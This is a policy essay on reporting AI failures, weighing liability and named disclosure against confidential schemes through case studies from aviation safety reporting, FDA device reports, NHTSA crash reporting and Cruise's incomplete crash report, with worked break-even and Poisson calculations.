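Supporters of liability think McGregor has the priorities wrong. The drivers lost a chance at a job, and a lawsuit may be their only way to get compensation. Ashdene also skipped a test that would have taken an afternoon. If skipping it has no consequences, the company will probably skip the next one, and a few hundred claims would change its behaviour faster than any database entry would.

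*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) formally models an AI vendor that decides how much to spend on avoiding harm. In the model, a duty to report incidents raises that spending in proportion to both the penalties that a report exposes the vendor to and the probability that an incident reaches the regulator in usable form. If only one incident in ten gets through, the duty provides a tenth of the incentive it would with full reporting. Liability for the harm itself also raises spending, and its direct effect in the model doesn't depend on records that the vendor controls. This result is idealised, because in a real court victims have to find out that they were harmed and prove who did it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that secrecy at AI labs makes this difficult.

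A company that keeps poor records can reduce its liability as well as its embarrassment. The social media cases show why that worries people. Reuters' *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that Meta had evidence from its own work that its products harmed users' mental health, yet told Congress it couldn't measure whether they harmed teenage girls. A corporate lawyer might conclude that Meta should never have done the research, but the plaintiffs would reply that nobody outside Meta would know about the research without discovery.

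Secrecy is most useful to a company that keeps failing. Schwartz describes several malpractice cases, collected by the legal scholar Tom Baker, in which health workers knew about a dangerous condition but did nothing about it until a patient was seriously injured and sued. Outside pressure has changed AI products too. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement, and that the robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. They attribute such changes to regulators, courts and the press rather than the companies' own disclosures.

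Courts can also deny privilege under the crime-fraud exception, which applies to communications in which a company used a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had supported Meta, the D.C. Court of Appeals declined in July 2026 to overturn a trial court's expansion of that exception in a dispute between Meta and the District of Columbia.

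### Does the fear of lawsuits cause the silence?

People in medicine have debated for decades whether doctors hide mistakes mainly because they fear lawsuits, but no comparable study has measured this for AI failures. Schwartz cites research suggesting that doctors who are rarely sued don't report more of their mistakes, which is evidence against lawsuits being the main reason. Doctors in specialties with few lawsuits under-report as well, and so do doctors in New Zealand, where patients receive compensation without having to prove fault. Shame and professional habit may matter as much as the fear of being sued.

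Schwartz also surveyed the members of a US association of hospital risk managers and interviewed 35 people who work on risk and patient safety. Of the survey respondents, 86% said their hospitals often or sometimes used the allegations in claims and lawsuits to improve safety, and 81% said the same of information from discovery. Lawsuits revealed problems that the hospitals' own reporting systems had missed. Only 413 people answered the survey, a response rate of about 8%, and people whose job is to learn from lawsuits may overstate how much they learn.

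Openness can save money. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation. Claims fell from 136 in 1999 to 61 in 2006, and the average cost of a lawsuit fell from about $406,000 to $228,000. Other changes over those years may explain part of the drop, and the hospitals were telling the injured patients, not the public. The equivalent for Ashdene would be to write to each of the 410 applicants and offer compensation.

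Yet the same interviews contain good evidence that legal discovery discourages frank analysis. In South Carolina, the law protected doctors' reviews of each other's mistakes but not nurses' reviews. One hospital there held no nurse reviews, although its risk manager thought they could be very useful. Two other hospitals discussed open lawsuits more often and in more detail once federal law protected those discussions. Legal exposure seems to have a strong effect on what people write down and a weaker one on whether they admit a mistake.

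The best figures on companies hiding failures come from cyberattacks. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne summarise their study of attacks on US public companies between 2010 and 2015, which compared 143 attacks that companies disclosed with 47 that they withheld until outsiders found them. In the month after the news came out, share prices fell by an average of 0.72% for the disclosed attacks and 3.56% for the hidden ones. Some of the difference could be investors punishing the concealment, but the hidden attacks were also more severe by a separate measure.

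Amir, Levi and Livne used the two figures to estimate when a manager would rather disclose an attack. They assumed that the losses companies disclose are spread evenly between zero and the worst loss a manager is willing to admit, which makes that worst loss twice the average, or 1.44%. If investors suspect a hidden attack, a manager who says nothing loses 3.56% multiplied by the probability they assign to it. The two losses are equal when that probability is about 40%. Below that, the manager loses less by staying silent.

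They think fear of lawsuits is probably the usual motive for silence, since lawsuits follow almost automatically when a company discloses an attack. But technology companies, which they treated as facing a higher risk of litigation, were more likely to disclose, perhaps because investors can also sue over concealment. The risk of being found out seems to matter at least as much as the consequences of disclosing. At Ashdene that risk is small, because the only outsiders affected are 410 people who each received an ordinary rejection letter.

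## Does confidentiality bring in more and better reports?

Confidentiality probably brings in more reports. The most careful comparisons suggest two or three times as many, though some accounts give far bigger increases. Nearly all the good evidence comes from aviation, where the reports come from individual pilots and air traffic controllers who worry about their licences. It is much less certain that a promise of confidentiality would persuade a company like Ashdene to report.

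### How the US aviation system works

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for passing such warnings to other airlines.

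The aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots and controllers had little reason to trust the agency, which could fine them or suspend their licences. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) recounts that many also believed it had manipulated or left out data from an earlier joint study of near collisions. *Secret is safe*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, says the airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not receive the reports itself. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run the scheme, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in April 1976. NASA doesn't allow its analysts to work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

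Anyone can file a report. In February 2026 airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports, and most of the rest came from private pilots and flight attendants. CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* describes a typical case. Its author, Gabriel Accascina, was flying himself around California when another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction. He thought the controller had cleared him into restricted airspace, but the instruction was to stay out, and he clipped the corner of it. He filed a report, which NASA would have handled roughly as follows:

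1. The reporter fills in a form online or on paper. A strip at the top carries the reporter's name and contact details, and NASA stamps it with the date.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. They forward anything about a crime to the Justice Department and anything about an accident to the official accident investigators. The FAA gets a copy in both cases, with the names still attached.
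3. If the report describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert, without names, to whoever has the authority to fix it.
4. An analyst may phone the reporter for more detail. In 1979 the analysts wanted to call back about 16% of reporters, and reached about 70% of those.
5. NASA removes everything that could identify the reporter or anyone else involved. It returns the strip to the reporter as a receipt, keeps no copy and destroys the original report.
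6. The most useful reports go into a public database. AOPA puts these at about 7% of the total. The airport may appear only as "ZZZ".

A report is therefore confidential while the analysts work on it and anonymous afterwards. Once NASA has returned the strip, it has no name to give a court, but it also can't contact the reporter if a new question comes up.

Immunity protects the pilot in a different way. NASA won't give the FAA a pilot's report, and the FAA's own rules forbid using one as evidence, except for crimes and accidents. But a controller may have seen the aircraft in the wrong airspace on radar, and the FAA can open a case on that basis. The pilot can then produce the returned strip. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if:

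- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that he or she reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she should have noticed it.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now receives more than 10,000 in a typical month, with over 2.3 million in total. NASA publishes lessons in a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, in research studies and in the database. By April 2026 it had also sent more than 8,150 alerts, though it can't order anyone to act on them.

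Many of the hazards are local. Eisenbraun describes a moonless night when controllers directed a pilot approaching Las Vegas over high ground at 3,500 feet. He had to ask at least three times before they told him that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. His was the second such report, so NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure. AOPA describes a solar power plant in the California desert whose mirrors were blinding pilots. After an alert, the plant's operators eventually repositioned the mirrors. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* includes a reply from Los Angeles airport, which agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might not see in bad weather. Fixing these hazards required knowing where they were, but an airline's name would have added little.

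To get the system started, the FAA had to agree to keep the names of airlines and the make and model of aircraft out of the database before pilots' and controllers' organisations would recommend it to their members. The restriction on make and model seems to have lapsed, since NASA has recently searched the database for faults in the Boeing 737.

### What happened when the rules changed

Eisenbraun says the number of reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over from the FAA. AOPA says the FAA's own scheme had received none in six months, which is hard to reconcile with a tenfold increase. The tenfold figure comes from supporters of the system testifying to Congress, so it is safer to conclude only that the FAA had received very few reports.

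The FAA's offer of immunity doesn't seem to have been enough to get pilots to report. According to Eisenbraun, the waiver of penalties began with the FAA's 1975 scheme. This suggests that pilots stayed away because of who would read their reports. But Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until 2018, told AOPA that an FAA official had insisted on making the immunity "really strong" during the move to NASA. If so, the immunity became stronger at the same time as the readers changed.

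The evidence is better on what happens when a regulator takes immunity away. The FAA ran a scheme for reporting near collisions from 1968 to 1971. It withdrew immunity after about a year, reports fell sharply, and it abandoned the scheme because too few came in to be useful.

In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to end immunity under ASRS too. He told Congress that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and lost another 116, about a quarter of the total, because of immunity. He also said that one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, replied that the FAA was at fault in 28% of the blocked cases because it had failed to check with NASA within the 45 days allowed.

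Until the two sides compromised, a single report protected everyone involved in an event. Afterwards it protected only the person who filed it, and only if that person had no earlier violation. Eisenbraun expected ASRS to lose some reports as a result, but annual reports rose from just over 5,000 in the late 1970s to 106,087 in 2023. Although more flights and online filing must account for some of that growth, narrowing the immunity didn't ruin the system while confidentiality stayed in place.

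### Denmark's accidental experiment

The closest thing to a test of confidentiality by itself was unplanned, and took place in Danish aviation. Danish pilots used to file reports voluntarily, with no protection from prosecution. In 1997 a freedom of information request forced the aviation authority to reveal what was in them. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors, says that by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. Airlines complained, and the accident investigators stopped sending the authority extra information. The figure comes from a line on a slide, without the underlying counts, and other things may have changed in those two years. But Denmark had neither immunity for pilots who reported nor a legal duty to report, so neither can explain the fall.

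In 2001 the Danish parliament passed a law that introduced mandatory reporting, immunity from prosecution and confidentiality together. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports must report a list of safety events, and can be fined if they don't. The authority may not prosecute them on the basis of their reports or release the reports to the press. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* adds that breaching the confidentiality is an offence. A person must report within 72 hours to get immunity, which doesn't cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.

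Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year under the law, compared with 15 the year before, according to GAIN Working Group E, an international group on aviation safety. Most of the increase came from a change in what they had to report, which now included equipment failures and small departures from procedure. A fairer comparison counts only reports of two aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow. These roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50.

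Reports from pilots rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). This increase may also be less impressive than it looks, because it could be mostly a recovery from the damage done in 1997. If reports were still at half their 1996 level when the law came in, a 75% rise would have brought them back to only 88% of that level (0.5 × 1.75 = 0.875).

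| Change | Confidentiality | Immunity | Legal duty | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US near-collision scheme, about 1969 | No known change | Withdrawn | None | Fell sharply |
| NASA replaces the FAA, 1976 | Stronger | Kept, perhaps strengthened | None | Few or none before, about 400 a month after |
| US compromise, 1979 | Unchanged | Narrowed | None | Grew over the following decades |
| Denmark, 1997 | Lost | None | None | Fell by half |
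| Denmark, 2001 | Guaranteed | Added | Added | Pilots' reports up over 75%, close approaches between aircraft about tripled |

These cases suggest that losing either confidentiality or immunity can badly damage a voluntary scheme. They can't show how much of the Danish increase came from the threat of a fine. The increase seems to have lasted, since Denmark received 3,617 reports in 2002 and averaged about 3,700 a year between the start of the new system and March 2007.

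### Are confidential reports better?

Confidential reports seem to be frank. About 70% of early ASRS reports concerned human error, and a NASA official told Congress that people often described mistakes they wouldn't admit to anyone else. Bond thought the reports were of little use. He complained that much of the data was unverified and nearly a year old. He also said his regional directors had unanimously found nothing significant in it that they didn't already know. The ASRS advisory committee, which included the pilots' and controllers' organisations, concluded the opposite. Both sides were defending their own interests, but the Las Vegas case is hard to reconcile with Bond's view.

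A frank report is more useful if somebody can check it. At Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, normally only the investigators know who filed a report. When two aircraft come too close, the investigators interview the controllers and review the radar and voice recordings. They can reveal the reporter's name to managers only in defined cases, such as gross negligence. ASRS gives its reporters more protection by deleting their names, but its analysts rely mainly on what the reporter wrote and perhaps a phone call.

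Denmark also has some evidence that the reports led to improvements. The reports showed that aircraft were straying onto runways mainly in leisure flying and largely at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. The authority had begun a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Runway incursions by private aircraft rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell every year to nine in 2006. Pilots could have become less willing to report them, but the total number of reports shows no sign of that. The authority could trace much of the problem to one airport only because it kept the airport's name.

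### Mixed results in medicine

The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law shielded the reports from discovery. But the survey recorded only intentions, and Schwartz's evidence on malpractice suggested that the law affects what hospital staff write down more than whether they admit a mistake.

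Wei and Heim also report that some people fear identification even in anonymous systems. A nurse on a small ward could reasonably doubt that leaving out her name would stop colleagues from recognising the event. This fear can also make staff less willing to report internally if they know that the law requires their hospital or company to pass reports on with names attached.

Hospital systems receive many reports of minor events. In one study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and less than 1% caused major harm. AI incident databases lack near misses like these. But the study covers only what staff reported, so we can't tell from it how much they left out. In another study, in an emergency department, staff identified the most new incidents, but patients, their families and risk managers found others. Protecting staff from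 blame doesn't bring in reports from patients.

### What gets companies to report?

Wei and Heim compared reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Voluntary schemes meant for learning tend to collect reports of near misses from individuals and promise them some protection. Regulators that want companies to report serious harm usually require it by law, and the recipient usually knows which company is reporting. Wei and Heim found little research on whether anonymity makes a difference when companies must report, which is the relevant question for AI deployers.

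In the US rail industry, confidentiality was of little use to workers whose employers hadn't joined the reporting scheme. The rail regulator had copied ASRS and had NASA run the copy, so railway workers got the same trusted recipient as pilots. But the scheme depended on railway companies agreeing to take part. Only 23 of about 800 did, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

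Aviation also treats companies differently from individuals. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) invites manufacturers and other approved companies to disclose apparent breaches directly to the FAA rather than through NASA. A legal column in the trade press, AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure*, warns companies that a similar programme offers weaker protection than ASRS. The FAA can refuse that protection even after a company has disclosed a breach, if it doubts that the company is qualified to do its work.

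Legal duties can bring in many reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers file 90% of the reports in the US drug regulator's central database because the law requires them to. Legal duties may also make companies more careful. Another study found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% after states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general.

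But companies exploit loopholes. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there stayed silent even when the thief had also taken the key. Carmakers facing vague rules on safety defects denied that any defects existed or answered regulators in confusing language. A legal duty to report works best for harms that are easy to define, which is probably why regulators often leave near misses to voluntary schemes.

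### A break-even calculation

In an invented example, companies have 1,000 AI failures in a year. A scheme that publishes company names receives reports of 5% of them, or 50 reports, and a confidential scheme receives reports of 30%, or 300. People can learn more in total from the confidential scheme if each of its reports is worth more than one sixth of a named report. In general, the break-even value is the named scheme's reporting rate divided by the confidential scheme's.

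The Danish figures suggest a smaller advantage. If confidentiality only doubles the number of reports, as the fall after 1997 implies, each confidential report has to be worth more than half as much as a named one for confidentiality to be the better choice. If it triples them, the threshold is one third. A report that explains the fault but omits the company's name could easily meet either threshold, while a vague paragraph about "a large employer" might not.

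Counting every report as new information also overstates the larger scheme's advantage. Suppose the 1,000 failures have 100 different causes, with ten failures each, and every failure is equally likely to be reported within each scheme. The chance that the named scheme receives at least one report of a given cause is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. For the confidential scheme it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The confidential scheme therefore receives reports of about 97 causes and the named one about 40. Six times as many reports reveal only 2.4 times as many causes, so the break-even value rises from 0.17 to 0.41.

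Spotting a pattern takes at least two reports of the same cause, and the extra reports help much more with this. On the same assumptions, the named scheme would receive two or more reports for about nine of the causes, and the confidential scheme for about 85. This advantage disappears if de-identification removes so much detail that nobody can tell when two reports describe the same fault.

The calculation also assumes that both schemes receive reports of the same kinds of failure. Companies might report minor failures to a confidential scheme and discuss serious ones only with their lawyers. The calculation also leaves out the people harmed, who may need the deployer's name to seek compensation, and the failures that never happen because a company feared publicity. If naming deployers prevented 100 of the 1,000 failures, a comparison of reports would not show that benefit.

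### Does the comparison with AI hold?

Several proposals for AI reporting borrow from ASRS, but aviation had advantages that would be hard to reproduce. The most important is that ASRS takes reports from individuals. The closest equivalent to such a reporter at Ashdene is the recruiter, who could report the faulty update to an independent body without asking the company. She might well do so if she trusted that body to hide her name. But she would be reporting her employer's failure as well as her own, and the report might still identify Ashdene after her name was removed.

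Immunity would be harder to copy. The FAA can promise not to fine a pilot because it issues the fines. Ashdene is more worried about claims from 410 rejected applicants, and no AI regulator could waive those without new legislation. ASRS also gives no protection to anyone reporting an accident. An AI scheme with a similar rule would protect a recruiter who caught the update in testing, but perhaps not one who discovered it after the program had rejected the applicants.

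Pilots also know that someone else may have seen their mistake, which makes immunity worth having. A reader commenting on the CircleID article notes that controllers can see what happens in the air without a report, while an AI oversight body would depend on companies volunteering the evidence. Bond said that an observer or third party had filed six out of ten reports of human error. In Denmark, a pilot's report about a controller's mistake can't be used against the controller as long as the controller reports it too, which gives both of them a good reason to file. Nobody outside Ashdene was watching its program, and a company that doesn't expect to be caught gains little from immunity.

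The comparison is stronger for shared equipment. Airlines fly the same types of aircraft into the same airports, so a warning from one crew is useful to thousands of others. Bought AI systems can be shared just as widely, and a report about Quillmere Screen 4.2 would help all 600 of its customers. But Wei and Heim note that general-purpose AI causes harm across many industries and involves far more kinds of organisation than aviation does. A fault in a hospital's chatbot may mean little to a parcel company, even if both use the same model. If Ashdene had built its own program, there might be no other users to warn, although other employers could still learn to test their updates.

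ASRS also had the backing of pilots' and controllers' organisations, which helped set its terms and then told their members to use it. Airlines run their own reporting programmes too. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* explains that these generally rest on an agreement between the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA, and can collect details about one company that a national system might never receive. Wei and Heim point out that the AI industry has almost no unions and that competition discourages its companies from sharing information. Deployers' staff are even less like pilots in this respect, since a recruiter who uses CV-screening software belongs to no profession that expects her to report its faults.

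## What is lost when the deployer's name is removed?

Suppose a confidential scheme for reporting AI failures publishes twelve reports in a year, each describing a CV-screening program at "a large employer" that marked down older applicants. Twelve employers may have installed the same faulty update, one employer may have misconfigured a sound program twelve times, or twelve people, such as recruiters, applicants and a union official, may each have reported the same failure. These cases need quite different remedies, but the reports look alike without the employers' names.

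| Explanation | Remedy | Details that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve employers, one faulty product | The provider withdraws the update and warns its other customers | The product and version, and a different employer in each report |
| One employer, twelve misuses | A regulator inspects that employer | The same employer in each report, with different dates |
| One failure, twelve reports | Analysts count the failure once | A number for the event |

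A code number works as well as a name for grouping related reports. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) gives one number to all reports of the same crash and another to all crashes involving the same vehicle. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, this matching can fail when a company omits the vehicle's identification number or gets it wrong.

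Poor identifiers can make a count too low or too high. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* describes filings to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US. One filing about pelvic mesh, a surgical implant, could appear in the public database as a single injury while the attached spreadsheet listed as many as 1,175. The maker of a heart-valve clip said it was hard to know whether it would be sending the FDA duplicates, because the patient registry it relied on had removed patients' identifiers.

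The FDA's public database also names the provider but hides the deployer. The FDA may not reveal which hospital reported a device, except in an enforcement case or to the manufacturer or certain federal officials and congressional committees (FindLaw, *What information from the reports do we disclose to the public?*). *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports about devices that use AI. The field for the event's location was empty or uninformative in all of them, compared with 90% of reports about devices in general.

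Removing the deployer's name matters more for AI than for most equipment, because a diagnostic program may work well on the patients it was trained on and badly on those of another hospital. If twelve wrong diagnoses all came from one hospital, the program may not suit the patients there, but if they came from twelve hospitals, the program itself is probably faulty. Without the hospitals' names, a reader of the public database can't tell which is the case.

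### Six reports about one employer

Names or codes also help analysts notice a deployer that fails unusually often. In an invented example, 200 employers use AI in hiring, and a scheme receives about 100 reports a year, an average of 0.5 per employer. One year it receives six about the same employer.

If reports arrive independently and every employer screens the same number of applicants, the number of reports about any one employer follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, unconnected events. The chance of exactly k reports is 0.607 × 0.5ᵏ / k!, where 0.607 is e to the power −0.5. The chance of six or more is therefore 0.000014, or about 1 in 70,000. Across 200 employers, the chance that at least one reaches six through bad luck is about 0.3%. An analyst who could see the names would probably call the employer with six reports the same day.

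An analyst who has only the total would see nothing odd. If one employer draws six reports in a year instead of the expected 0.5, the expected total rises from 100 to 105.5. A yearly total that averages 100 typically varies by about ten in either direction (the square root of 100), and it reaches 106 or more in about 29% of ordinary years. If the employer kept drawing six reports a year, the excess would take about 13 years to reach twice the typical variation in the accumulated total, and by then changes in how many companies use AI would have hidden it.

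The figure of 1 in 70,000 depends heavily on the two assumptions. Suppose instead that reports come in clusters, with three people complaining about each faulty update. An average of 0.5 reports a year then means one faulty update every six years. An employer needs only two faulty updates in a year to reach six reports. The chance of that is about 1 in 80, so two or three of the 200 employers would reach six reports each year by chance. An analyst can correct for this by counting events instead of reports, but only if each report identifies the event it describes.

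The assumption of equal use matters even more. If the employer with six reports screens ten times as many applicants as the average, its expected number of reports is five, and it has a 38% chance of receiving six or more. Naming it without usage figures would make a big, ordinary employer look dangerous.

Real databases have this problem. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood-sugar monitor, account for 594 of the 943 reports that Babic and colleagues studied. They decline to conclude that either product is poor, because nobody knows how often people use each device, and the manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. NHTSA doesn't make companies report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel, and it warns that its crash counts are not rates.

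### The FDA's hidden device reports

An analyst can work with a code in place of the deployer's name, but people who want compensation or a safer product need the real name. From the late 1990s until 2019, the FDA kept millions of reports about named products out of its public database.

The FDA's alternative summary reporting programme let some manufacturers send it periodic spreadsheets of injuries and malfunctions instead of filing a public report for each one. The agency granted 108 exemptions, but deaths still had to go into the public database. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official, told KFF Health News that about 15 staff had been reviewing thousands of reports a month, many of them so similar that the work was "mind-numbing". Jeff Shuren, the head of the FDA's device centre, likewise argued in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that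 summaries of well-known problems had left staff more time to look for new ones.

Surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue, were among the exempt devices. When one locked up during an operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched the public database for similar cases and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000. A hospital that compared products by their public reports would have been badly misled. A former manager at a device company pointed out that sales representatives could print the public reports and ignore the rest.

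The FDA released 5.7 million previously hidden records in June 2019. KFF Health News' *Medical Device Failures Brought To Light Now Bolster Lawsuits And Research* describes how people used them. Lorraine Bonner, a retired doctor, had needed several more operations after the staples in her colon leaked, and had felt as though she was the only one. When she read about the hidden reports, she decided to sue the manufacturer, Covidien, which denies her claims. The ECRI Institute, a non-profit that advises hospitals on device safety, named misuse of staplers as the year's top technology hazard and told surgeons to have a backup plan. The FDA reviewed the safety of staplers and later increased its oversight of them.

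The FDA had hidden whole reports, so the case can't show what would have happened if the agency had published the faults and left out only the manufacturers' names. Both the hospitals, which were the deployers here, and their patients lost information. Madris Tomes, a former FDA manager who now analyses device data, complained that even the 2019 release didn't show what had happened to the patients.

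Still, the case weakens the argument that a confidential record is enough if the regulator has the full file. The FDA had been collecting stapler reports for almost two decades, yet Robert Califf, a former commissioner of the agency, told KFF Health News he had never heard of the programme. Outsiders who could see the records found uses for them that FDA staff had not.

Ashdene's rejected applicants are in a position similar to Bonner's before she read the article, except that they may not know anything went wrong. If a patient asks, the FDA will give them everything a report contains about them. An equivalent right for job applicants would help only those who already suspected that a report existed.

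### Crash reports that name the company

Since 2021 an NHTSA order has required the companies it lists to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving, and NHTSA publishes the reports with the companies' names. The order applies to both manufacturers and operators of self-driving vehicles, so a robotaxi company has to report as a deployer even if it bought the technology. A crash counts if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

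The rules distinguish between self-driving systems and driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays responsible. Companies must report a driver-assistance crash if someone died or went to hospital, if it involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an airbag opened. For self-driving vehicles, they must also report crashes in which a vehicle needed towing and many that only damaged property.

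NHTSA relaxed several of these duties in June 2025:

- Companies have five days to report the most severe crashes, where they previously had one.
- They report less severe self-driving crashes monthly, generally only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.
- Usually only one company has to report each crash, unless another has different information.
- They no longer have to update a report on a fixed schedule when they have nothing new to add.

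Having one report per crash makes crashes easier to count, but analysts will less often have a second company's account to compare with the first.

Regulators can use named reports to find companies that need attention. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes an investigation that began in May 2026, after NHTSA linked 16 crashes in Texas to vehicles using Avride's software. Some of the vehicles changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to slow for stopped ones. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles to update the software. Avride said its crashes were falling relative to mileage, but outsiders can't check that from the crash reports alone.

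NHTSA could have made that connection without publishing Avride's name, as long as it knew the name itself. Public names are useful when the regulator has missed something, because a bystander can petition for an investigation only if they know whose vehicle it was. In September 2026 someone sent NHTSA three links to videos and petitioned it to investigate whether Tesla's robotaxis were speeding in school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records that the agency began reviewing the allegation within three weeks.

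### A name without an explanation

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential as business information: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was in conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) directs companies to limit such requests to what the law protects. But once a company properly files a request, NHTSA withholds the information until its chief lawyer decides whether the request is justified.

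Companies differ widely in how often they withhold crash narratives from the public. Lambert (2026) found in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla had filed about 85% of the industry's driver-assistance reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, and had withheld the narrative in 99.9% of them. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none. The public files therefore show that Tesla's cars crashed with the automation on, but they rarely show what the automation did.

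Tesla's large share isn't evidence that its system is worse. Lambert believes Tesla's customers drive more miles with driver assistance than any other company's. A company with good monitoring also has more crashes to report. NHTSA notes that some cars send crash data to the manufacturer automatically, while makers of less connected cars may learn of a crash only if the owner complains.

These Tesla reports name the company but omit the account of what happened, which is the reverse of a good confidential record. Another carmaker could learn more from an unnamed manufacturer's account of how its software mistook a parked lorry for open road than from hundreds of Tesla entries with the account removed. By contrast, The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a 2026 report that names Waymo and omits only the day and the streets. An SUV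 approached at high speed and hit the back of a robotaxi that was waiting at a red light. A count of crashes by company would include this one in Waymo's total, and only the narrative shows that Waymo's software probably did nothing wrong.

Withholding the narrative hasn't kept Tesla's crashes entirely private. The reports still include the city, month, time, type of road and vehicle, and Lambert has been comparing these with local news and police accounts to work out which fatal crashes the reports describe. Someone could use the same method on an AI scheme that removed Ashdene's name but kept its town, industry and the date of the failure, if a newspaper had covered the failure.

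### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The car hit her and stopped. Its sensors didn't detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise had developed the system and was operating the car, so it was both provider and deployer.

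Cruise had to report the crash to NHTSA within a day. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA on a video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but because of technical problems the part with the dragging didn't play. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging, although it gave NHTSA a copy of the full video the same day. Its follow-up report on 11 October left out the dragging too. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise first described the dragging in a crash report on 3 November, a month after the crash.

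By then the omission hardly mattered commercially, because California had revoked Cruise's licence to carry passengers without a driver and the company had suspended driverless operations nationwide (Fortune, 2024). In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and in November it admitted the false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. When it reviewed its earlier filings, it found four more that needed extra detail, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

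Cruise reported the crash on time but left out the worst part, the dragging, despite a legal duty to report and public attention. People who favour confidentiality could cite this as evidence that such pressures don't make companies candid. But confidentiality might not have helped, because Cruise also omitted the dragging from a private call with the regulator. The case is better evidence for requiring records that a company can't easily edit, such as video or logs. It also shows why a regulator needs to know who filed a report. NHTSA could compare Cruise's narrative with the company's own video and penalise it for the difference, which would be impossible with an anonymous report.

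The settlement also filled one of the gaps in the crash data. For at least two years, Cruise had to tell NHTSA every 90 days how many vehicles it was running and how many miles they had driven in each postcode area. With those figures, NHTSA could calculate a crash rate. NHTSA could ask every deployer for the same figures, including those that have not filed a false report.

### Does naming improve conduct?

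The best test of public naming against confidential feedback comes from Wisconsin hospitals. In 2001 an association of employers rated 24 hospitals on deaths and complications and published the ratings, including in the local newspaper. Researchers then randomly assigned the state's other general hospitals to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report.

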